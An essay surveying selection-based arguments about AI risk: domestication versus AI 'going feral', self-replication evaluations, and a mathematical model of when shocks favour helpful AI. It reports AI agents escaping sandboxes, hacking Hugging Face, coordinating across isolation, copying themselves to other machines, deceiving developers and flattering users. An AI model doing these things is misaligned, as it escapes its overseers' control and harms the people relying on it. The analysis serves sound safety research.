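In the comments on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, one reader objected that ants are enormously successful without being very clever, and are well adapted to their surroundings even though biological evolution is slow. The reader argued that small programs could copy themselves with very few resources and take useful parts from competitors, so huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

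This changes the question from which systems survive to which would win a fight for control. It may also overestimate humans' ability to win such a fight, since the red imported fire ant is still in the US despite a government eradication campaign that began in 1957.

Intelligence uses resources, and selection can remove it where its benefits don't outweigh that use. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. The parasites in Tierra and the market that charged agents for every token are similar cases.

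Selection probably favours intelligence in some niches and simplicity in others, and both kinds of system can thrive at once, as people and ants do. This weakens the claim that everything converges on intelligence, but the concern remains because the niches that reward intelligence may be the ones that give a system the most power over everyone else.

### Whether anyone holds the view under attack

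Some readers complained, with some justification, that the essay attacks a view nobody holds. The orthogonality thesis is about which designs are possible, and its defenders can agree that competition would make some goals more common than others. Even the strong form in Arbital concerns how complicated or inefficient a paperclip maximiser would have to be, so evidence about which systems win in competition bears on it only indirectly.

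But lumpenspace mainly objects to inferring from the thesis that, because a paperclip maximiser is possible, real training and competition could plausibly produce something like it. Bostrom does make one claim about likelihood, that a superintelligence valuing only the digits of pi is probably technically easier to build than one valuing human welfare. This claim is about what designers could build, though, and such a system might still lose to its rivals. The two sides therefore disagree about less than the essay's title suggests.

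### What would count against the argument

The April 2026 essay lists observations that would count against its view, which makes it easier to test than the other versions of the argument. One is that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even when their understanding of the world changes a great deal. Researchers can already look for this by comparing versions of a model from different stages of training. Apollo Research's finding about reward-seeking is hard to interpret. Reward is the literal training target, which suggests that narrow goals can persist. But seeking reward also works in almost any training task, which makes it look more like the general drive that lumpenspace expects.

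Another is that self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general interest in keeping their options open. Researchers could test this on a small scale today by giving an agent an odd goal, letting it rewrite its own instructions for a few hundred rounds and checking whether the goal survives. They could also have copies of the same model compete for computing power under different instructions, to see whether agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. But the essay specifies a complex environment for this contest, so its author could dismiss a defeat in a simple simulation.

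The view would also be weaker if reflection didn't tend to make people or AI systems less committed to narrow goals. Plenty of human experience bears on this, but some people change their goals after long reflection and others don't, and the essay doesn't specify how strong the tendency must be for the argument to hold.

The last item is an early winner that locks in a petty goal before selection can act. According to lumpenspace, this would make the view much less comforting, even if it were right about the long run. Tests on today's systems can't rule out this outcome, and by the time anyone observed it, it would be too late to respond.

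## The case that people breed AI systems, and whether they still control the copying

Hendrycks infers selfishness from competition between AI systems, and lumpenspace infers a drive towards intelligence. Both assume that AI systems compete more or less as organisms do. Other writers reject this because people decide which AI systems to build, sell and replace.

### Intelligence without a survival instinct

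The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave a short version of this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Animals want to survive, and many want to dominate others, because animals without those drives left fewer offspring. AI systems have no such history. In a passage that Boudry quotes, LeCun says that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it.

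One objection is that a survival drive could arise without evolution. Bostrom argues that surviving helps with almost any final goal. Boudry replies on the website Human Progress that no chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, even though it can't win while unplugged. Its goal covers only the moves on the board. He thinks designers can similarly limit other systems by giving them goals that apply only while they are running and that people can change at any time. That may be harder with an agent that works on a task for weeks and can see the server it runs on, because it can plan for a shutdown as one of the obstacles to its task.

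The other objection is that LeCun's point is about the past. AI systems may not have gone through natural selection before, but Hendrycks says they are going through it now. Boudry and Friederich therefore defend a stronger version of the argument, accepting that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions but denying that selfishness follows.

### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who introduced "Darwinian spaces" in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Each dimension of such a space is one way a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. Empires, for example, grow and displace one another, but they have no clear offspring, so Boudry and Friederich count them as a marginal case. Four of the dimensions matter most for AI.

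The first is how accurately traits are copied. Selection requires copying that is accurate enough to preserve useful traits but makes occasional errors, which produce new ones. When an animal or plant cell copies its DNA, it makes at most about one lasting error per ten billion letters, which is less than one per copy of the human genome. Computers usually copy a model's weights without errors. A population of exact copies can grow or shrink but can't adapt, which is true of most computer viruses. In AI, new variants come mainly from people who retrain models or rewrite their prompts.

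Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, an imaginary map on which each point is a possible design and its height is that design's fitness. On a smooth landscape, a small change in design changes fitness only slightly, so a population can climb in small steps. On a rugged one, it may get stuck on a low peak because every route to a higher one first leads down. AI developers can cross these valleys by working on an unpromising design in private for a year and releasing it only once it performs well. Training is closer to the textbook case, because it improves a model through a great many small adjustments.

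AI lineages also borrow from one another, which the textbook case leaves out. Developers adopt one another's published methods. They also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and this can pass habits from one company's models to a rival's. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix. They are right that selection between lineages weakens, because a losing company can copy the winner's advantage. But selection can still favor individual traits, as it does when bacteria exchange genes for antibiotic resistance. If flattery keeps customers, borrowing could spread it through the industry faster. Borrowing therefore makes AI less like the textbook case, but not clearly safer.

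Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the foresight of whoever does the selecting. An engineer, unlike a drought, can often predict what a change will do and reject it in advance. People can use foresight both in producing variants and in choosing among them, and the choosing matters more. A breeder who keeps only tame animals will end up with tame animals even if the variation is random. Boudry and Friederich place AI far from blind evolution on this dimension, pointing out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

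However, AI systems could also select with foresight. Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably plan their own evolution, and they count this as non-blind selection too. This works as a reply to Hendrycks, whose prediction of selfishness relies on blind selection, but it should not reassure people much if the AI systems' purposes conflict with ours.

### What breeders can and can't control

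Domestication is the obvious analogy for selection with foresight. Biologists commonly call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by this standard, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

Dogs show that selection by people need not produce selfishness. Dogs vary, they pass on their traits, and those that attack people are often killed or kept from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold and the selection is harsh, yet most breeds are friendly. Companies do something similar when they retrain a chatbot that has encouraged a user to commit suicide. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. The criticism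 seems right, at least while people do the choosing and can see what they are choosing.

They also stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some people have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill.

Breeders also can't always change one trait without changing others. In the simulated market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents. The correlation was almost as strong when agents dropped out at random, so it came from the language model and not from the market. Charging for tokens therefore also selected for inaccuracy, which nobody intended. In eight of the ten runs with this charge, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, so no accurate lineage was left. Plant breeders have had similar surprises, including new potato varieties that turned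 out to be poisonous.

The history of domestication is also more complicated than the analogy suggests. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, dispute the common view that domestication is a human achievement and that domestic species are those under human control. They say that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions, and that no existing definition reliably separates them from other species. Dogs may be an example, since on one popular account their ancestors were wolves that scavenged near human camps long before anybody bred them deliberately. So calling an AI system "domesticated" doesn't settle the important question of whether people can stop it from being copied or succeeded by others like it.

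### The record of aircraft and reactors

Even if people do the choosing, competition might push them into choices that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that other dangerous technologies became safer in competitive markets. Airlines compete fiercely, but an airline with a bad safety record loses business because passengers care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had expected competition to erode safety standards.

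These examples refute the idea that competition always makes a technology more dangerous. Much of the safety came from regulation and public fear, though, so they don't show that competition makes a technology safe by itself. It also helped that a plane crash is hard to hide and that investigators can usually determine who was responsible. By contrast, if an AI agent quietly misleads a regulator on its owner's behalf, the public may never find out, and the owner may be happy with the result.

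Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences between reactors and AI. First, reactor engineers can list the main ways a core might melt down, but a general-purpose AI can fail in so many ways that regulators may not foresee them all. They accept this difference, but add that a wide range of uses will also bring a wide range of tests, none of which rewards selfishness. Second, engineers understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and still produced docile animals.

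That reply is weaker for AI, because an AI could work out what its developers are looking for and pretend to have it, which a puppy can't do with a breeder. Boudry and Friederich respond that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. This is a good point about evolution, but Christiano's account of influence-seeking offers another explanation, in which the training process produces influence-seekers before anybody chooses among the finished systems. Boudry and Friederich say their argument doesn't rule out such scenarios, which they regard as a different kind of danger from natural selection.

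### Systems selected to please

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a related argument in *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026. He thinks AI is closer to a resource, a pool of abilities that we can combine and direct, than to the creature people imagine. In nature, an organism that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants. Developers, however, select parameters, architectures, training methods and data for task performance, not for the system's own survival. The resulting systems respond when somebody gives them work and have no need to pursue anything in between. One application may also use dozens of models briefly, which makes it unclear what would be trying to survive.

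Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave like creatures. They learn from text written by people who value their lives and seek power, so they can imitate such behaviour when the context prompts it. Developers might also build long-running agents on purpose. He thinks these risks come from particular conditions and design choices, and are therefore easier to correct than a survival drive around which everything else is organised.

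He adds that people who see AI as a creature have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerously autonomous, while he only has to show that some capable designs remain steerable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable, but it doesn't answer the argument from selection, because steerable designs could exist and still not spread. A company that uses short-lived, closely supervised models might lose business to a rival whose agent runs unsupervised for months. Selection can also favour systems that tend to stay in use, for example because staff depend on them, even if no developer intended this.

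Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a conclusion similar to Drexler's by asking where values come from. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and energy, and natural selection has given it internal mechanisms that stand in for selection. An animal's distaste for bitterness, for example, makes it spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. A language model has no comparable needs. Data centre staff supply its electricity, and if the supply failed, the model would stop without trying to restore it. AI systems are selected for their usefulness to people, so Heylighen expects them to be submissive and sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear.

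Neither Drexler nor Heylighen finds this entirely reassuring. Drexler draws a comparison with social media algorithms, which did what companies selected them to do but also caused addiction and polarisation. Heylighen says that chatbots have already encouraged some users' unhealthy beliefs to the point of psychosis or suicide. A flattering system gives users what they ask for, but it may be just as indifferent to their welfare as a system that ignores them.

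Heylighen's argument also depends on someone else providing the computers and the power. A program that had to find its own hardware to keep running would face a problem much more like an organism's, and versions that solved it better would spread.

### The exchange between Boudry and Müller's team

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if highly intelligent AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations, selection could well make them selfish and resistant to being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that return to living and breeding on their own.

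In April 2026, Müller and colleagues published their warning about evolvable AI. Boudry answered in an essay, which also appeared in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He then condensed it into a letter to the journal PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, in which he wrote that the team had overstated how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller and colleagues published a reply on 2 July, and Boudry responded to it.

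Müller's team fears that breeding AI systems for intelligence will weaken people's control over them. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control, which shows that ability and disobedience are separate. But being good at chess doesn't help a program escape from its computer, whereas some skills that companies want in a coding agent, such as finding software flaws and managing servers, would.

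They also disagree about models with openly published weights. Müller's team says that some of the many people using these models will select for virality or for getting past filters, which looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares the users to medieval farmers and dog owners, who bred without a central plan and produced many varieties. He thinks such varied preferences make AI systems less likely to converge on a single selfish type. He may be right about the average system. But if even one version in a thousand can spread by itself, the other 999 won't stop it by being harmless, and the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

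Deception is another point of dispute. Müller's team argues in its reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that this could help them gain the ability to copy themselves. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that deception in biology benefits the deceiver. A moth's deceptive markings help its genes to spread, even though the moth doesn't know what it is doing. A language model gets no such benefit from lying, so he regards its deception as mere appearance, like a declaration of love from a chatbot playing a romantic role.

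This matters more for whether selection has given AI a drive of its own than for whether people can keep control. A model that copies itself to another computer while role-playing a rogue AI has still copied itself. Boudry accepts a similar point in his Human Progress article, saying that role-play that works like deception is reason enough not to give AI agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts. He also argues that deception currently puts a model at a disadvantage because laboratories retrain models that show it, but his argument applies only to deception that the laboratories detect.

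The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle tends to leave out the harm done by caution. Denmark, for example, suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he is open to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supports the team's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. So the two sides differ more about how urgent the danger from these agents is than about how to handle them.

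Boudry thinks some AI systems are bound to go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting down the feral ones. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. But biologists blame a chytrid fungus for the extinction of dozens of amphibian species, and Boudry himself mentions that our ancestors drove several large mammals to extinction. He adds that those animals were no match for humans, whereas feral AI would have to compete with capable domesticated AI. This gives some reason for hope, provided the domesticated systems remain capable and obedient.

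A reader of his essay suggested another reason for hope. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred to be friendly. Escaped AI systems might likewise keep much of the docility they were trained to have. But they would keep it only until selection wore it away, which could happen quickly because AI generations could be very short. We also can't count on domesticated systems failing outside human care. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, but that some have established themselves there anyway.

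### Whether people still control the copying

The domestication argument is only as strong as people's control over copying, which varies greatly. That control is strongest when a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers and decides when to replace it. Even then, AI systems are doing more of the work of producing their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from engineers writing code themselves to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It says agents might build and train new models in future. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), each version of Claude could then build the next with no human involvement. Anthropic warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control. People could still decide whether to release each new model, but they would need to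 understand the model they were approving.

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over copying immediately. Distillation weakens control even if the weights stay secret, because a competitor can use it to copy some of the model's abilities, possibly without the safeguards.

Models copying themselves would be a further step, and tests of this ability have changed quickly. In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that two openly available models had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The result was limited because the models already had access to their own files and a computer to run them on.

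RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in April 2025, tested the wider set of abilities an AI would need to spread in the real world. Its 20 groups of tasks covered obtaining money, computing power and model weights, installing copies on other computers and keeping them running. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

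Later results were more worrying. The website Live in the Future reports on tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which agents hacked into remote computers and copied themselves there. The success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching the higher figure. If attempts are independent, the average number needed to produce one copy fell from about 17 to fewer than two. Computers with good defences would be harder targets, so these rates don't show how fast such a model would spread in practice. But they suggest that lack of ability is becoming a weaker safeguard. The website also says that during the same year Anthropic dropped self-replication from the triggers for its strictest safety measures, and that OpenAI reclassified it as a research topic.

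In October 2026 Anthropic warned about self-replication by much smaller models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that models with up to 30 billion parameters (learned numbers) could already carry out many of the individual steps of replication, but made mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach that level by the end of 2026, and models that copy their own weights between cheap household devices may be possible soon afterwards.

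Switching off a data centre would not stop such a program, because it would have no central point to shut off. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, notes that the models in question are cheap and freely available. Zhou and Freeman expect the program to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. But if the number doubled every four days and nothing got in the way, one copy would become about a million in 80 days. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect and to prepare for a world in which such programs "are here to stay".

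Copying alone wouldn't amount to evolution, because selection can't act on identical copies. But little more may be needed. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, 25 rounds of rewording the prompts transformed the population's behaviour without any change to the model's weights. An escaped model that rewrote its own instructions and passed them on would provide the same kind of inherited variation. Attempts to remove the copies would then select for the versions that were hardest to remove. A lineage that doubled every four days would go through about 90 doublings in a year, whereas Lo and Zhao expect one to four generations a year when people do the training and deployment.

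Real incidents are harder to interpret than tests. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* objected that an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of its isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, moving between public services over a weekend without human help. If so, people lost control of the agent for a time. But the reader didn't describe a lasting population of copies, so the incident is better evidence of weak containment than of feral evolution.

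### What would show that control had been lost

Rana and Singh argue that regulators should assess how evolvable a system is, as well as how capable, biased or deceptive it is. They also want the assessment to cover everything around the model, which makes sense because tools and stored instructions can change and spread while the weights stay the same.

A useful measure for models that copy themselves is how many new copies each copy produces before somebody removes it, which is similar to the measure epidemiologists use for disease. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below one, though it may do some damage first. If the number stays above one despite serious attempts at removal, people have lost control of the copying. Evidence of evolution would be an even stronger sign of lost control, for example if the copies that survived several clean-ups were better at hiding than the original,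 and their descendants were too.

People could also lose control without any model escaping. A company might try to withdraw a harmful model and find that hospitals and banks can't operate without it. Or it might order its AI agents to stop building a successor and later discover that they had finished it.

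## The case that shocks can favour AI that helps people

In his 1863 letter, Samuel Butler also suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us to exist. Lo and Zhao ask when natural selection would favour such machines, and conclude that dependence alone isn't enough. Helping people puts a system at a disadvantage to rivals that don't help, so helping spreads only if the helpful systems get something in return that their rivals don't.

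Shocks can reward AI systems for helping people. Copies of a model share weights, data centres and suppliers, so they tend to fail together, and they may need people to get them running again. If people give priority to systems that have helped them, helping works like insurance, using resources in normal times but improving the chance of recovery after a disaster. This can happen even if AI systems don't care about people or foresee the disaster, because lineages that happen to help end up with more copies afterwards.

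### Why it can be best for copies to differ

The model builds on an older one about animals. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) describes imaginary animals that make one choice in their lives, whether to nest in a valley or on a plateau. In 75% of generations the weather is sunny, and only the valley nesters have offspring. In the other 25% it rains, the valley floods, and only the plateau nesters have offspring. The animals can't predict the weather, and they inherit only a probability of choosing the valley.

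The valley offers any single animal better odds, but a type that always nests there dies out the first time it rains. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, where successful nesters had three offspring each, this type grew from ten animals to nearly 16 million in thirteen generations and had none left in the fourteenth. A type that chose the valley 75% of the time had about 31,000 members when the other type peaked, but it reached 174 million by generation 25. With all-or-nothing outcomes like these, a type grows fastest in the long run if its choices match the odds, a strategy called probability matching. Mixing has this advantage only because all the animals face the same weather.

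*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. A lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies put the task first, even though copies then succeed only 68% of the time on average, rather than the 80% they would achieve by always choosing the task. A lineage whose copies all choose the task would do best in a test environment that rewarded only the task, but it would die out the first time the environment rewarded the rule.

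### The price of helping and the payout

In Lo and Zhao's model, each copy of an AI system earns resources, such as revenue, that it can use to make more copies. A self-directed copy uses all of its resources this way, while a helpful copy spends a fraction c of them on a service to people, such as public health work or maintaining infrastructure.

In each generation, a shock hits every copy at once with probability p. People then restore each helpful copy with probability s and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, where s is the targeting accuracy. At 100%, people restore only the helpful copies, and at 50% they restore both kinds at the same rate. Copies may also recover without people.

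Let H stand for human repair capacity, measured as the number of copies in the next generation that each restored copy provides. R is self-repair capacity, the number that each copy provides after a shock without human help, and m is the number of successors a self-directed copy has in a normal generation. If people give only restoration, and no rewards in normal times, the average numbers of successors are:

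| | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | sH + R | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed copy | (1 − s)H + R | m |

Now suppose a share f of a lineage's copies is helpful. After a shock the lineage grows by a factor of (1 − s)H + R + f(2s − 1)H, and in a normal generation by m(1 − fc). Its long-run growth rate is therefore:

p × ln[(1 − s)H + R + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) × ln[m(1 − fc)]

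Raising f increases the first part and reduces the second. The best share is the one at which a little more helping would gain exactly as much as it lost:

p(2s − 1)H / [(1 − s)H + R + f(2s − 1)H] = (1 − p)c / (1 − fc)

Solving for f gives the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(R/H)/(2s − 1)

The formula applies when s is above 50%. If the result is negative, selection favours no helping, and if it is above 1, selection favours helping by every copy.

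Lo and Zhao call p/c the hedge, the largest share that restoration alone can support. It is small when shocks are rare relative to how much a lineage gives up by helping, because the lineage bears that loss in every normal generation and benefits only after a shock. The next term is leakage, the loss of incentive when people restore self-directed copies by mistake. The last is substitution, which grows as copies become better at recovering by themselves.

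### A worked example

This example assumes a 2% chance of a shock per generation and a cost of 10%. If a generation lasts three months to a year, a shock occurs about once every 12 to 50 years.

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair as a share of human repair | Favoured share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 20.4% or more | 0 |
| 85.5% or less | 0 | 0 |

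With perfect targeting and no self-repair, a lineage that is 20% helpful gives up 2% of its growth in each normal generation, and people can restore a fifth of the lineage after a shock. A fully self-directed lineage grows slightly faster until the first shock wipes it out. A fully helpful lineage loses much less in the shock, but it gives up 10% of its growth in every normal generation, which outweighs the protection because shocks are so rare.

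The effect is fragile. At 95% accuracy, leakage takes away about 5 percentage points, and self-repair at a tenth of human capacity takes away another 11. Once self-repair reaches about a fifth of human capacity, selection doesn't favour helping at any level of accuracy. Even if copies can't repair themselves, selection favours helping only if people are right more than 85.5% of the time.

The formula also shows that Butler's suggestion is incomplete, because AI lineages' need for people is not enough to make selection favour helping them. Suppose an AI lineage cures a disease, and people become more numerous and better able to repair computers. If people then repair every lineage equally, the helpful one has used resources to produce a benefit that its rivals share, so selection works against it.

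Rewards in normal times can favour helping much more strongly than rescues can. Suppose people give the copies they favour a bonus worth a fraction B of a normal generation's yield. Selection then favours every copy helping once (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is the accuracy of targeting and c is the fraction of yield a copy gives up by helping. If s is 95% and c is 10%, a bonus of just over 11% is enough, even without shocks. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with targeting accuracy in a role like that of relatedness. Accurate everyday rewards for good behaviour may therefore be a more promising tool than offering rescue during shocks.

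Rescue also stops working as insurance if copies fail separately. Suppose each self-directed copy has one successor in a normal generation, as does each restored copy. If a random 2% of copies fail in every generation, even perfectly targeted rescue gives helpful copies an average advantage of only 0.02 successors, while helping reduces their average by 0.098. The self-directed lineage wins easily because enough of its copies always survive to continue it. Running a model on varied hardware in several countries would therefore make it more reliable but could also remove the selection for helping.

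### How the advantage disappears

Lineages can spend resources on their own recovery, for example on backups that don't need human operators. With 95% accuracy, a human repair capacity of 1 and helping taking up 10% of resources, each unit spent on helping brings nine units of extra repair from people. If a unit spent on self-repair brings more than nine, selection favours lineages that stop helping altogether and put the resources into backups. Helping stops abruptly at that point, whereas it declines gradually when self-repair improves without using resources. Some models can already copy themselves onto new machines in tests, so it would be unwise to assume that self-repair will keep requiring many resources.

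The number of AI copies can also outgrow people's ability to repair them. Suppose 1% of copies could recover from a shock unaided, and people could restore only a fixed number. In the worked example with perfect targeting, selection for helping would end once there were about 20 times as many copies as people could restore. If AI can grow in the long run without human repair, selection for helping ends permanently. Otherwise, shocks keep shrinking the population, and selection for helping returns each time the population becomes small enough.

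How much this dilution matters depends on the kind of repair. An engineer replacing a burnt-out server can't work in another building at the same time, but a software patch can fix a million copies as easily as ten. Lo and Zhao allow for both kinds in different parts of their analysis.

Checking which AI systems have been helpful takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the good behaviour it encourages, including people who never check. Lo and Zhao model this with careful people, who target their help, and others, who restore systems at random. Natural selection removes careful people unless they get some extra benefit. Even with that benefit, carefulness can spread only once enough people are already careful. In the worked example with no self-repair, more than 71% of people would have to be careful for selection to favour any helping by AI, even if careful people never made a mistake.

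This is the least convincing part of the model, because it treats carefulness as an inherited trait that spreads when careful people have more children. Societies usually deal with shared costs much faster, through laws, taxes and insurance. A government could audit AI systems before a disaster and decide which ones to restore first. But companies or countries could still free-ride on each other. For example, a hospital group that restores the cheapest system without checking its record saves money and leaves the checking to others.

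When evaluation is imperfect, harsh penalties for unhelpful systems can favour systems that only appear helpful or that escape human control.

### Enough help to survive

Selection could favour some helping and still leave people worse off. To study this, Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to AI's influence, people need the helpful share to exceed:

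harm / (harm + benefit)

Here harm is the effect of a unit of self-directed activity and benefit is the effect of a unit of helpful activity. If they are equal, at least half of AI activity has to be helpful. In the worked example, rescue can support a helpful share of at most a fifth, which would be enough only if helpful activity did more than four times as much good per unit as self-directed activity did harm. If the helpful share is too low and AI can outgrow people without their help, the model's human population eventually declines towards zero.

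A self-directed copy in the model puts all its earnings into making more copies, but it might earn them by translating documents for customers who are glad to pay. The model assumes that these copies harm people and doesn't include the benefits of such trade. Its warnings about human decline therefore apply to AI whose ordinary activity hurts people, for example by taking land and energy they need.

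The model is less bleak for people if AI can't repair itself at all. In one simulation, people target their help with 80% accuracy, and selection favours a helpful share of 20%, below the 32% that people need. As AI multiplies, the human population shrinks, which reduces its capacity to repair AI. Each shock then does more damage to the AI population, which eventually collapses. People recover, and AI starts to grow again. People aren't secure in this simulation, but AI can't eliminate them without losing its means of recovery.

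When AI can repair itself, the outcome can depend on whether human repair capacity grows enough in time. Lo and Zhao simulated a world where shocks come in 10% of AI generations, helping uses 20% of a copy's resources, people target their help with 98% accuracy, and self-repair capacity is 0.5. People again need more than 32% of AI to be helpful, which in this world requires human repair capacity to be about 5.8 times self-repair capacity. Human repair capacity starts much too low for that, but AI is still scarce enough for the human population to grow, and repair capacity grows with it.

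In 52% of 1,000 random sequences of shocks, the share of AI that helps people passed 32% within ten human generations. From then on, more people meant more repair capacity, which meant more helpful AI, and the human population kept growing. People did not necessarily die out in all of the other runs.

Two runs with the same starting conditions ended differently because of the timing of shocks. In one, five shocks in the first human generation held back the AI population, and the helpful share passed 32% in the fourth generation. In the other, only one shock came in the first generation. AI multiplied quickly, its growing influence turned human growth negative, and the favoured share of helping fell to zero. More frequent early shocks helped people by giving them time to build up their capacity to repair AI.

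Lo and Zhao chose the numbers to illustrate how the two populations interact, so the 52% is not an estimate of humanity's chances. It does show that luck alone can produce opposite outcomes from the same rules and starting conditions.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The formula assumes that the copies in a lineage choose separately whether to help, so that some are helpful and others self-directed when a shock arrives. But copies with the same weights might all make the same choice. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao examine the extreme case where every copy in a lineage acts alike in each generation. Such a lineage can't have just a few helpful members to help it survive a shock, so selection favours either complete helpfulness or none.

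This makes helping much harder to sustain. With a 2% shock probability, a 10% cost and no self-repair, selection favours helping only if targeting accuracy is above about 99.4%. At 95% accuracy, the favoured share drops from 15% to zero. Even with perfect targeting, selection favours helping only if self-repair stays below about 0.6% of human capacity, compared with 20% in the original model.

Real AI agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, though investigators also found cases of refusal and restraint. The agents didn't all behave alike, but they influenced one another, so their choices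 weren't independent. We could judge much better whether the insurance effect is realistic if we knew how strongly copies' choices are correlated.

Another difficulty is that selection would be slow. In the example with 95% accuracy and self-repair at a tenth of human capacity, a lineage with the ideal helpful share of about 4% has only a tiny advantage over a fully self-directed one. It would take about 1,800 generations, or 460 to 1,800 years, to double in size relative to its rival. Much would change in that time, including the costs and capacities that determine the ideal share.

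Slow selection can also preserve helpfulness for a while. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations in which penalties and rewards had made most behaviour helpful, then removed both. In the three cases they tried, the helpful share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation (50 AI generations). Selection would eventually bring it down to between 20% and 48%, but getting close to those levels typically took 12 to 45 human generations. Helpfulness can disappear faster when people restore systems without any targeting. Even if helping reduces a lineage's growth by only 5% per generation, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 generations without a shock.

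Real AI systems may adapt faster by learning than they would through selection alone. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, find that selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best type starts out rare, while systems that pass on what they learn, or that test several versions of themselves and keep the best, can adapt sooner. But these systems adapt to whatever their evaluation measures, so if it measures the wrong thing, a more extensive search leads them to the wrong behaviour faster.

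The worked example also depends on what counts as a generation, as Lo and Zhao point out. Suppose there is one shock every 50 years and helping costs a tenth of a generation's resources, however long the generation is. With yearly generations, the probability of a shock is 2% per generation, and rescue can support a helpful share of up to 20%. With three-month generations, the probability falls to 0.5% and the maximum share to 5%. If developers replace their models more often but disasters stay as rare, rescue becomes a weaker incentive.

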